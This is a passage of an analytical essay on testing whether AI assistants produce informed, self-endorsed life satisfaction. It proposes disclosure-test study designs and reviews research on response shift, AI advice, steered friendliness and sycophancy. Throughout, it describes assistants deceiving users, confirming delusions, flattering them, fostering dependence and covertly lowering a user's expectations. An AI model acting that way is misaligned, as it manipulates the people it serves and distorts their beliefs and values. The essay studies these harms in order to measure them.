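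Psychologists often use the Satisfaction with Life Scale instead. People rate their agreement with each of five statements from 1 to 7, so the total runs from 5 to 35, and 20 is neutral. According to *Intake of Raw Fruits and Vegetables Is Associated With Better Mental Health*, one statement is that your life is mostly close to ideal, and another is that you would change hardly anything if you could live it again. Older adults in *Routineness of Social Interactions Is Associated With Higher Affective Well-Being* averaged about 27, with a standard deviation of just under 6, and their answers to the five statements agreed closely with one another. Calculating roughly from those figures, someone whose satisfaction had not changed would often score 2 or 3 points differently the second time, but would seldom move by more than 5.

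### The procedure

A study of an assistant could go as follows:

1. Everyone fills in the scale and names the parts of life that matter most to them. They also say which kinds of influence they would accept from an assistant, such as an attempt to lower their expectations.
2. The researchers assign people at random to use the assistant or to join a control group that goes without it.
3. Six months later, everyone fills in the scale again.
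4. The researchers tell everyone the relevant facts about their own lives. They also tell the assistant's users what it did to influence them and what its developer trained it to achieve.
5. Everyone rates their life again, as it was just before they heard all this.
6. The assistant's users answer questions about process endorsement. Did they notice the influence? Would they have agreed to it at the start? Do they want to keep the outlook it gave them?
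7. The users give up the assistant for several weeks, and then everyone fills in the scale one last time.

Researchers have to ask users what influence they find acceptable before the conversations begin, because six months of conversation may change the answer. If the bookkeeper says at the outset that she doesn't want to be talked out of retraining, the researchers have something close to what Christman's original test requires. Her answer is still only a guide, since many people would refuse to have their expectations lowered if asked in those terms but would gladly accept it from a therapist who explained why.

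The wait before the follow-up gives consequences time to appear. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to measure delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards a person's goals, partly because people get used to whatever cheered them up at first. Both measures would be worth adding here. The researchers should closely read the transcripts of a bookkeeper who is much more satisfied but has made no progress towards retraining and no longer mentions it.

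Researchers should list the facts before they see the user's ratings, or they may be tempted to pick the ones that will change her answer. The list should include welcome facts, such as the grant she missed, as well as unwelcome ones. It will never cover K*, everything relevant that she could learn, because nobody can check what her employer privately thinks of her. Her new rating is therefore an estimate of S(K*) that is only as good as the list.

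Step 5 asks about her life before the disclosure because, as with the deceived businessman, finding out may itself make her life worse for a while. The last rating is taken weeks later, so that she has time to get over the shock, and it also shows whether her satisfaction lasts without the assistant. A fall at that point is ambiguous, however, since people also become less satisfied when a good friend moves away.

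### What one score shows and what a control group adds

Suppose the bookkeeper scores 18 at the start, 26 after six months with an assistant, and 20 after the disclosure. She has lost six of the eight points she gained. That fall is slightly more than chance would usually produce in one person, but the remaining gain of two points could easily be chance.

Averages over a few hundred people would be much steadier, but they would still mislead without a control group. Suppose the assistant's users average 18, 26 and 20, while the control group averages 18, 21 and 19. People often volunteer for such studies at a low point and then recover without help, which would explain the control group's rise of 3. The users rose by 8, so the assistant added only 5 of those points. The control group's later fall of 2 shows how people respond to bad news about pay and prospects when no assistant has been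 reassuring them. After the disclosure, the users are only 1 point ahead of the control group, so they have lost 4 of the 5 points the assistant added.

If the control group had fallen as far as the users, its satisfaction would have been just as badly informed. The assistant would then have failed to tell users something useful, but would not have caused their ignorance.

### Whether her standards have moved

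The disclosure test can show that a user's satisfaction depended on something she didn't know. It is worse at showing that her standards have changed, a problem medical researchers have studied for decades. They noticed that people with life-threatening diseases often report a stable or even improving quality of life. One explanation is response shift, a change in self-rating that comes from changed standards rather than changed circumstances.

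The term comes from education research. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort et al., 2021) describes how George Howard and his colleagues evaluated a course in 1979 that was meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards the participants rated themselves as more dogmatic, although in interviews they said the course had helped. Howard thought their idea of what counted as dogmatic had changed, so he asked them to rate their earlier selves again by their new standards. This method is called the then-test, and the difference between the two ratings of their earlier selves measures the shift.

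*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient called Bill, who rated his pain 8 before radiation therapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thinks the 8 should have been a 6. By his present standards, his pain has improved by 1 point instead of 3.

Researchers could ask the bookkeeper the same question at her follow-up, before anyone discloses anything. She rated her life at 18 when the study began and rates it at 26 now. Suppose she now gives her life at the start of the study a 24. By her present standards, her life has improved by only 2 points, which suggests that the other 6 points of the increase came from lowering her standards.

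Another possible explanation is that the assistant falsely told her that her employer valued her. She would then think better of the months before she heard it and re-rate them higher, even if her standards hadn't changed. To distinguish the two explanations, the researchers could split the disclosure into two parts, telling her the facts about her life first and the assistant's methods second, and ask for a rating after each. The invented scores below show what they might find.

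| What the assistant did | Start | Follow-up | Start, re-rated at follow-up | After the facts | After the methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped her find a better job | 18 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 26 |
| Told her falsely that her employer valued her | 18 | 26 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| Taught her to expect little | 18 | 26 | 24 | 26 | 20 |
| Offered an open reframing | 18 | 26 | 24 | 26 | 26 |

The third bookkeeper already knew the facts about her job, so hearing them again doesn't change her score. Her score falls when she learns how the assistant wore down her ambition, because she rejects the new standards and goes back to her old ones. The fourth bookkeeper's standards also changed, but she knew what the exercise was for and is happy with the result. The then-test can therefore show that a person's standards have changed, but not whether she approves of how they changed.

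A bookkeeper whom the discouraging assistant had completely persuaded would also score 26 after both disclosures, so her scores would be identical to those of the woman who chose the reframing. The case of the trusting daughter raises the same problem. What the bookkeeper said at the start about acceptable influence might still distinguish the two women.

Standards can also rise. *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II* quotes a patient who said, "I never knew that I could feel like this". If a good assistant shows the bookkeeper how much better work can be, she may lower her rating of her old life from 18 to 14. Comparing 26 with the original 18 would then understate how much the assistant had helped her.

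An effect as large as 6 points would be surprising. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, mostly of patients, and 130 had found some response shift. But the median shift on the then-test was only 0.22 standard deviations, or a little over 1 point on the Satisfaction with Life Scale. These patients were adapting to illness, and few of them had a persuasive companion trying to change their expectations every evening. The closest medical parallel is probably psychoeducation, in which clinicians teach patients about their condition. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* lists it among the things that can change how patients answer.

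Medical researchers mostly treat response shift as a nuisance, which makes sense for pain. Vanier and colleagues describe someone who rates his back pain 5 out of 10, then suffers the much worse pain of renal colic and afterwards rates the same back pain 3. His back hurts as much as before, and only his use of the scale has changed. But a person who asks less of her life may really be more satisfied with it, and the autonomy condition is about that kind of shift. The bookkeeper might instead have used the scale differently, perhaps after hearing about someone whose life was dreadful, and her score would still be 24.

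### Faults of the then-test

The then-test assumes that people remember their earlier lives accurately, and that they judge past and present by the same standards when they rate both in one sitting. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) checked both assumptions by asking 24 cancer patients to think aloud. The patients answered seven questions before radiotherapy. About six weeks later they answered them again, and then re-rated the earlier period.

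Neither assumption was well supported. Patients referred to the same period as before and described it in a similar way in only 60 of 162 answers. Asking both questions on the same day also did not ensure that patients used the same standard for both. Their standards of comparison differed in 83 cases between the follow-up and the then-test, compared with 70 between the first interview and the follow-up. For example, one woman compared her present life with her life before cancer, then compared her earlier life with the present.

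The study was small and its criteria were strict. In the first interview, some patients also ignored the instruction to consider a single week, so not every mismatch was a failure of memory. Still, the interviewers made an effort to jog patients' memories, and a short online form would do much less to help people remember.

These errors need not cancel out. *Relationships Between Self-Rated Health at Three Time Points* reports that people tend to overrate their past health. If they do the same with their past lives, the bookkeeper's 24 is too high. If she thinks little has changed at work, she may also start from her present 26 and assume she felt about the same six months ago. Psychologists call this kind of assumption an implicit theory of change. Someone who expects an assistant to have helped would instead remember her old life as worse than it was.

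*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a study of older hospital patients, adjusted the then-test for recall errors. But some researchers have argued that a patient may forget her old rating because her standards have changed. If so, the adjustment could remove part of the change in standards that the then-test is meant to measure. The order of the questions seems to matter less. A breast cancer study described in *Item response theory and factor analysis* randomised whether the then-test came before or after the follow-up rating and found no effect.

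### Measuring standards without memory

Anchoring vignettes avoid the problem of memory. They are short descriptions of imaginary people, which participants rate at the start and again at follow-up. One might describe Maria, who has done the same office job for six years without a raise, likes her colleagues and once hoped to retrain. If a participant rates Maria's life at 17 in January and 23 in July, Maria's life hasn't changed, so the participant's standards for such a life have fallen.

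This method works only if people judge themselves as they judge others. Celie, in *The Color Purple*, judged herself differently, so her ratings of Maria might never have changed. The bookkeeper might also remember the rating she gave Maria last time, although the researchers could avoid this by using several descriptions of equally good lives.

Sawatzky and colleagues describe another method, which uses a ladder. People describe the best and worst lives they can imagine for themselves as the top and bottom rungs, then place their current life between them. At the follow-up they describe both extremes again and place the old ones on the new ladder, which they may extend in either direction. Suppose the bookkeeper's best life used to be running an accounts department and is now a quiet office with no arguments. If she places the old one well above the top of her new ladder, she still thinks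 it better but no longer believes she could have it, whereas if she places it halfway down, she no longer wants it.

It would also help to ask people what they had in mind when they gave a rating. *Response shifting*, a 2026 synthesis of 14 interview-based studies, found that patients' standards changed for reasons that included comparing themselves with people in poorer health. If a bookkeeper says she used to compare her job with her sister's and now compares it with being unemployed, that could help explain a change in her rating.

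### Passing moods

The assistant that chatted with the bookkeeper every evening may just have put her in a good mood before she filled in the scale. How much that matters depends on how much mood affects people's ratings of their lives as a whole.

In *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found what looked like a large effect of mood on reported life satisfaction. In one experiment, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail, and those who described a happy event then rated their lives much higher. In the other, an interviewer telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People called on sunny days reported being about 1.7 points more satisfied on a 10-point scale, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer mentioned the weather first. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people take their mood as evidence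 about their lives unless something else explains the mood.

Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that the 1.7-point weather effect is larger than the difference between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed, which is about 1.5 points. Later studies with far more people found that weather made essentially no difference, both in 90,000 Australian survey answers and in a sample of about a million Americans.

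Weather may have only a weak effect on mood, so experiments that change mood directly are a better test. According to Lucas, the early experiments had about 11 people in each condition and reported effects on life satisfaction of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations. The same procedures had no larger an effect on mood itself, which is hard to believe if mood is only one influence on the rating. In nine replications, each with five to ten times as many people as the original, the estimated effect was around 0.15 standard deviations. That is less than 1 point on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, so a good mood on the day could not explain a gain of 8 points.

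Feelings and satisfaction go together in daily life. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, which asked people about both repeatedly, concludes that people mostly rely on their current feelings when they judge their satisfaction. But the data are correlational, so something else, such as a good week at work, could improve both. Lucas cites a three-month study in which moods varied considerably while life satisfaction hardly changed.

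What people have just been thinking about can have a larger effect. In Gallup surveys, Americans were noticeably less satisfied with their lives when the interviewer had just asked them about politics. The effect disappeared when a question about their own lives came in between. The bookkeeper should therefore not fill in the scale right after a conversation about her employer, and she should first answer a neutral question or two about her life.

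None of these experiments kept anyone cheerful for six months. If the evening chats did, her better spirits would be part of the life she was rating, not just a passing mood.

### Asking again after something has happened

A follow-up on a fixed date may come too early. If the assistant advised the bookkeeper to wait for her annual review, she cannot know how good the advice was until the review. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called BITE that waits for a relevant event before asking people to reconsider.

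BITE is a Chrome extension. When a user's conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini falls under one of nine topics, such as travel, job applications or relationships, a pop-up prompts the user to rate the answer for qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trustworthiness. The extension then searches Gmail for an email on the same topic that shares enough of the conversation's vocabulary, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about hotels. When it finds one, it displays the old exchange and prompts the user to say whether the advice influenced their decision and whether they would now rate it differently. It also requests permission to share the browsing history from the time in between, which otherwise stays on the user's computer.

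Eight people, five of them students, used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and the participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust ratings changed for 40 of these conversations and fell for 32. The average fall was 0.38 points on a 5-point scale (p = .045), and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 22 if nothing had really changed. Ratings of accuracy and clarity also mostly fell when they changed, but of the five qualities rated, only trust passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With so few people and five comparisons, this is weak evidence of a general pattern.

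The reasons people gave are more informative. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed. Another rated an answer higher after reading several papers on the subject. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes may reflect hindsight. The questions also led one person to notice how affirming the assistant was and to take its praise less seriously. That was probably good for her, but a study of induced contentment could reduce the contentment it is trying to measure by asking about it.

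BITE measures opinions of advice, not life satisfaction, and most of the conversations were about homework. A longer study could still borrow its trigger and repeat the life satisfaction questions after a pay review or a job interview. It would also need to keep the fixed date, because the discouraged bookkeeper has stopped applying for jobs, so no employer will send her an email that triggers the questions.

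### What disclosure distorts

Telling people about an influence also influences them. The researchers could tell the bookkeeper that other firms pay a third more than hers, or that hers pays a quarter less than they do. These statements are equivalent, but one may upset her more. Descriptions of the assistant's methods are even easier to slant, since "it helped you accept your job" and "it talked you out of leaving" could describe the same transcript. As a precaution, researchers can prepare two fair versions and assign them at random. If the average score afterwards is 20 with one and 24 with the other, they can conclude only that informed satisfaction lies roughly in that range.

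People may also guess what the researchers expect. Someone who has just heard a solemn account of how a machine manipulated her may think she is supposed to be less satisfied.

Just naming a cause of someone's feelings might change their rating, as it seemed to when Schwarz and Clore's interviewer mentioned the weather. O'Donnell, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Life satisfaction and happiness in patients shielding from the COVID-19 global pandemic*, tried something similar with 200 kidney transplant patients who were isolating at home. Interviewers asked 114 of them how the pandemic was making them feel before asking about their lives. These patients rated their life satisfaction about 1 point higher out of 10 than the other 86. O'Donnell and colleagues infer that the question gave patients something outside themselves to blame for a low mood. But the other patients weren't asked any comparable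 question, so the first group may simply have liked being asked. Either way, a bookkeeper who learns that an assistant has been influencing her feelings might adjust her rating for reasons unrelated to how well informed she is. Giving some users a disclosure about a harmless feature of the assistant would show how large this effect was.

Resentment is likely to lower ratings. A user who is furious with the assistant may mark down everything connected with it, including a job she loves and found with its help. Asking her to rate the assistant and her life separately would let her express her anger in the first answer, and she gives the last rating after she has had weeks to calm down. Some users will be annoyed with the researchers instead. Anderson and colleagues mention that heavy-handed guidance can provoke reactance, the urge to resist being steered, and a user who feels this may defend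 the assistant more warmly than before.

Self-justification would keep the rating too high. If the bookkeeper has let two good vacancies pass because the assistant told her to be content, it would be less painful to say that she never wanted those jobs than to admit she was wrong. Her score would then stay at 26 after the disclosure because she was defending her decision. The researchers could look at what she does next, since someone who insists that she is content but starts applying for jobs the following week has probably changed her mind. They could also ask her about a stranger in the same position, though the experience machine surveys suggest that people judge strangers' lives differently from their own.

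The most serious objection to disclosure is that it can hurt people. Vanier and colleagues list coping among the causes of response shift. A man caring for a wife with dementia may have learned, perhaps with an assistant's encouragement, to be grateful for an hour in the garden. Telling him how far his expectations have fallen would do him no good if he can't improve his circumstances. The researchers could leave out facts that a person can do nothing about, and ask everyone at the start what they would not want to hear. That would make the test less complete, but the researchers would have no right to take away a man's consolation for the sake of a more complete test.

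People who ask not to hear the facts are often afraid that they would mind them, so a study that respects their wishes will tend to underestimate how much contentment depends on ignorance. Researchers can at least count the refusals at the disclosure stage. If 30% of the assistant's users would rather not know, compared with only 10% of the control group, the assistant has probably given some of its users something they are afraid to lose.

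## What transcripts and trials show so far

Researchers have so far done the parts of such a study separately. Some have analysed large numbers of conversations without asking the users how their lives were going. Others have asked people how they felt after minutes or weeks of talking to an assistant, without then telling them what they might have missed and asking again.

The largest analysis is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma led the project while at Anthropic. The researchers wanted to know how often an assistant leaves its user with false beliefs, with value judgments that don't reflect the user's own values, or taking actions that go against those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would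 clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her, without her noticing, into putting economic needs ahead of the environment. Or she might keep accurate beliefs and her own values but let the assistant draft a public comment that misstates her position.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

A transcript rarely shows what someone deeply values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated, on a four-level scale, how easily a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

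| Level | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant is accurate and corrects mistakes. | It helps the user work out their own values. | The user stays in charge. |
| Mild | It lets a minor error pass. | The user sometimes asks its opinion on values. | The user asks for direction on small decisions. |
| Moderate | It endorses a questionable belief or gives biased information. | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong. | The user hands over some significant decisions. |
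| Severe | It confirms a delusion or makes something up. | The user leaves moral judgment to it altogether. | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. |

Sharma and colleagues used models to screen and rate the conversations because there were too many for people to read, and privacy rules would have prevented it anyway. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. When Sharma and colleagues compared the larger model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level. That standard is lenient on a four-level scale, since a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the "severe" ones. The small model kept almost 90% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential for distortion or showed other warning signs,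 such as a user in crisis. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their rates as precise.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential was less common for value judgments and actions, but each rate was still above 1 in 10,000. If an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

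The average is a poor estimate for conversations like the bookkeeper's, because about 40% of the conversations were about software development, where fewer than 1% had moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each for health and for society and culture. It also rose with the user's vulnerability and dependence on the assistant. Roughly 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

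### How the ratings relate to the two conditions

The information condition concerns distorted beliefs. The assistant rarely invented facts. Far more often, it agreed with what the user already believed or claimed more exact knowledge than anyone could have. The most common subject was what other people think and feel, so the assistant that told the bookkeeper her employer valued her made a typical mistake.

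A model rating that conversation could detect that the assistant had no grounds for the claim, but not whether the claim was true. Sumner's condition depends on the truth and on whether knowing it would change how satisfied she is. The ratings also don't measure satisfaction. In some of the worst conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Those users had badly distorted beliefs but probably little contentment for Sumner's condition to discount.

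Distorted value judgments correspond to the autonomy condition, though less closely. In most of the cases the model rated, users delegated the judgment, asking Claude for a moral verdict and accepting it. They asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they had handled an argument well. Claude often answered confidently, and they rarely pushed back. But someone who asks for an opinion has invited its influence, and might not object when she learns how it affected her. Christman's test could then count the resulting judgment as her own.

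By contrast, the bookkeeper never asked the discouraging assistant what a person should want from a job. Under the scheme above, subtle influence on a user who keeps her own authority counts as mild. Sharma and colleagues also rated each conversation separately, so six months of discouraging remarks would be rated as a series of mild conversations.

### Signs of realised harm

When a conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion, the larger model also checked for signs that the distortion had happened. For beliefs, it was enough that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on one. For value judgments and actions, the main signs were regret or resentment.

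It found realised distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720) and of actions in 0.018% (about 270). Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them still believed what Claude had confirmed. Others had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, and the summaries of these conversations include the phrase "it wasn't me".

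The model found no realised distortion of value judgments in 1.5 million conversations. Zero cases would normally mean a true rate below about 2 in a million, but this limit applies only to cases the model could recognise, in which a user realises that a judgment was not really theirs and tells Claude so before the conversation ends. The model would miss a bookkeeper who has come to share the assistant's view of work and so sees nothing to report. Sharma and colleagues compare people like her to those who lose themselves in a relationship and notice only years later.

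There is some evidence that recognisable cases exist. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, Sharma and colleagues report approval rates for realised distortion of value judgments, so the model must have found some cases there. Such conversations probably include more strong reactions than ordinary ones. It seems that users very rarely say that an assistant has distorted their values. Researchers cannot tell from transcripts of single conversations how often it happens without users saying so. They would have to follow the same users over many conversations and finish with a disclosure test.

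### Why distorted conversations got more thumbs-up

The separate sample contained over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, each with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, whether the potential distortion was of beliefs, value judgments or actions. The pattern was similar across subjects, so generous ratings of conversations about relationships cannot be the whole explanation.

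The ratings do not prove that users liked the distortion itself. Somebody in distress may be grateful for a long, patient conversation even if it included one piece of bad advice. Nobody knows how these users would have rated a more careful answer, because they never saw one. Still, if they had found this behaviour obvious and unpleasant, they should have given lower ratings.

In cases of realised distortion, approval was again above average where users had adopted false beliefs, but far below average where their value judgments or actions had gone wrong. Part of this contrast comes from the definitions, since the model often identified distorted judgments and actions by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. But the contrast also shows that a thumbs-up depends on what the user believes at the time. A user who believes a falsehood approves of the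 conversation that persuaded him, and may stop approving when he finds out, just as the deceived businessman gives his 9 out of 10 without knowing the facts.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also grew during the year, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. New versions of Claude came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in it, or the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

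### What a preference model favoured

If users approve of distortion, a preference model trained on human choices might learn to reward it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a bad answer, for instance by asking the assistant to confirm a doubtful claim or say what the user should do, and kept the 360 most likely to elicit one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which answers would disempower the user.

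The researchers used the preference model to pick the best answer from increasingly large sets of candidates. If the model scored disempowering answers higher, they should have become more common among the picks as the sets grew. Their frequency changed little, so the model did not show the bias found in the thumbs-up data, but it also did little to reduce disempowering answers.

This is only mildly encouraging. Choosing among 32 answers usually changes an assistant's behaviour much less than a full course of training does, so a weak bias might not have shown up. Opus also judged inconsistently. It sometimes passed one of two answers with identical advice only because that answer added a phrase such as "but you know best". When a user asked for a moral opinion, simply giving one counted as disempowering, while declining or turning the question back to the user's own values did not. That is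 stricter than the autonomy condition, which a frank opinion can easily meet if the user wanted it. A test for induced contentment would need pairs of answers that please users equally but differ in whether users would still be pleased after learning the facts.

### Happier after five minutes

Experiments, unlike transcripts, can compare people who used an assistant with similar people who did something else. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports the shortest of these experiments. In it, 334 people had three conversations of about five minutes each with a chatbot, on topics such as gratitude, guilt or a time they felt depressed. Another 193 people spent about a minute writing a journal entry on each of 12 such topics. After each topic, everyone answered "How happy are you right now?" from 0 to 100.

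People were happier after talking to the chatbot than after journaling on nine of the 12 topics. The advantage was about 7 points larger for unpleasant topics than for pleasant ones. The chatbot matched its tone to the user's but was nearly always a little more cheerful, and people discussing something painful gradually became more cheerful too. Their first messages to the chatbot were neither longer nor happier than the journal entries, which suggests that the difference came from what the chatbot wrote. Some of it could also have come from the extra time, since a conversation took about five times as long as writing a journal entry.

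A hedonist would count this as a small benefit, and may well be right. But the experiment didn't measure life satisfaction or either of Sumner's conditions. Someone who felt less guilty after talking to the chatbot might have gained a fairer view of what she did, or might have accepted an excuse. To tell which, Heffner and colleagues would have had to check what the chatbot told her against what happened, point out anything it had wrongly excused, and ask how she felt a few days later.

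### Advice that people follow

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did question participants again later. They recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of the British population, for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed a hobby. About 95% of all participants returned two to three weeks later.

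By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. They were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People also tended to follow advice more when the model flattered them, although that result comes from an exploratory analysis and the experiment did not vary flattery.

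Following advice did not lead to a lasting advantage. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, on topics from mood and sleep to social life, into a single wellbeing score, a type of score that normally has a standard deviation of about 1. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Between 6% and 8% of people in each group had developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, so there doesn't seem to be a subgroup harmed by the advice that the averages miss.

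Anderson and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that assistants are not serving people well, which goes a little beyond the result. Everyone in the trial talked to GPT-4o, so it shows that discussing a problem was no better than discussing a hobby, but not that either was useless. Two or three weeks is also a very short time to judge career advice. If the bookkeeper had been in the trial, she might have found her grant by the follow-up, but she would not have started the course. The researchers also filtered out harmful advice that would otherwise have reached 22 participants.

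The trial measured neither condition. It found no lasting gain in wellbeing, but an unchanged score can result from two changes that cancel out. Good advice might improve a person's job and also raise her expectations of it, whereas bad advice might only lower her expectations. To tell these apart, Luettgau and colleagues would have had to ask people to re-rate their earlier lives, check whether their circumstances had improved, and tell them what the advice had left out. They would also have had to report life satisfaction separately, since a score that includes sleep and physical symptoms can change for many other reasons.

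### Four weeks with a friendly assistant

A single conversation may be too little to change anyone's standards. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The assistant was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. To control how hard it tried to befriend people, the researchers identified a pattern in its internal activity that went with joking, confiding and claiming to have feelings, then added or subtracted that pattern in different amounts. At a setting of +1 the assistant was effusive, at −1 it was cold, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Each person kept the same setting throughout. Half discussed personal matters and half British politics.

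In the first conversation, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because people found the friendly versions less engaging than at first and the cold ones more engaging. A developer who relied on ratings from first conversations would therefore have overestimated the lasting appeal of friendliness nearly threefold. People did not find the friendly versions more helpful at any point.

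Users' attachment followed a different course. People with a friendly assistant were sadder when conversations ended, and the difference averaged about 6 points over the month and grew with time. At the end, they were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The effects were strongest at a friendliness setting of about +0.5, and higher settings began to put people off. An analysis of other companies' models put the typical 2025 release at about +0.3.

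Kirk and colleagues measured participants' depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month, and summarised the answers as emotional and social health. The friendly versions had no detectable effect on either. The estimates were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, with ranges that rule out effects larger than about 0.1. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Mood did improve after conversations with a friendly assistant, but this benefit shrank over the month.

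Approval and later wellbeing clearly differed here. People rated friendly versions higher at first, but the difference was much smaller later, and friendly versions showed no advantage on the measures of health. This gap reflects a failure to help more than a harm. Kirk and colleagues also classed 23% of people as wanting the assistant more while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependence. About a quarter of people would fall into this group if liking and wanting had each risen or fallen at random, so the 23% alone is little cause for alarm. The comparison between versions is better evidence, and it implies one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, or one for every 11 if they also discussed personal matters.

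Some of Kirk and colleagues' measures come close to testing Sumner's conditions, though the study was not designed to do so. People with a friendly assistant became about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious and have feelings, a change that did not appear in people who had only one conversation. Whether or not the belief is true, the researchers produced it by adjusting the assistant's style. If someone enjoys the assistant's company because she thinks it cares about her, the information condition applies. The autonomy condition applies to her new wish for AI companionship. To find out whether she would stand by the belief or the wish, the researchers would have needed to tell her which setting she had been given and what it was meant to do, and then ask her again.

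### Flattery and other people

The trials of friendliness and advice left open what happens when an assistant mainly agrees with people. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied this with real conflicts between people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). According to Sharma and colleagues, talking to a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, add that a single conversation made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict.

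A user in this position may be satisfied with how she behaved only because she has heard only her own side of the quarrel. Because the problem is one of information, researchers could run an unusually practical disclosure test. They could ask the other person for an account of the quarrel, show it to the user, and see whether she still thinks she was right. Intentions measured straight after a conversation don't show how she would respond to that account, whether she later made up with the other person, or whether she was glad that she hadn't.

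Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng, followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, many of them questionable, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The neutral version laid out several points of view without taking sides. Any difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups must come from the flattery, whereas a difference between the sycophantic and challenging groups could also come from the absence of challenge.

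People felt better after talking to the sycophantic version of the assistant, found it more helpful and felt that it understood them. But by the end of the three weeks, they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to ask the assistant for personal advice as close friends and family. General mood over the period did not differ between the versions.

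The lower satisfaction with other people bears most directly on standards. The sycophantic group spent as much time with others as the neutral group and felt about equally understood by them. Both groups felt more understood by other people than by the assistant, but the gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that effortless understanding from an assistant can raise the standard to which people hold everyone else.

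The drop in social satisfaction is small and the measure was exploratory, so the finding needs replicating. One rival explanation is that the assistant had turned people against those they were quarrelling with. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in a further experiment with 1,099 people. After a single conversation, people who used the sycophantic version were no more likely to blame the other person than those who used the neutral one. This is slightly at odds with Cheng's result, though refusing to see your own part in a quarrel is not quite the same as blaming someone else for it.

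If the explanation is right, the sycophantic assistant made people less content by raising their standards for their friends, who hadn't changed, whereas the bookkeeper's assistant made her more content by lowering her standards for work. Sumner's conditions can also be applied to this dissatisfaction. The researchers could have measured standards directly by asking people, before and after, to rate the same description of a decent but distracted friend. They could then have told the sycophantic group that the assistant had instructions to agree with them, and some would presumably have decided that their friends had been doing quite well after all.

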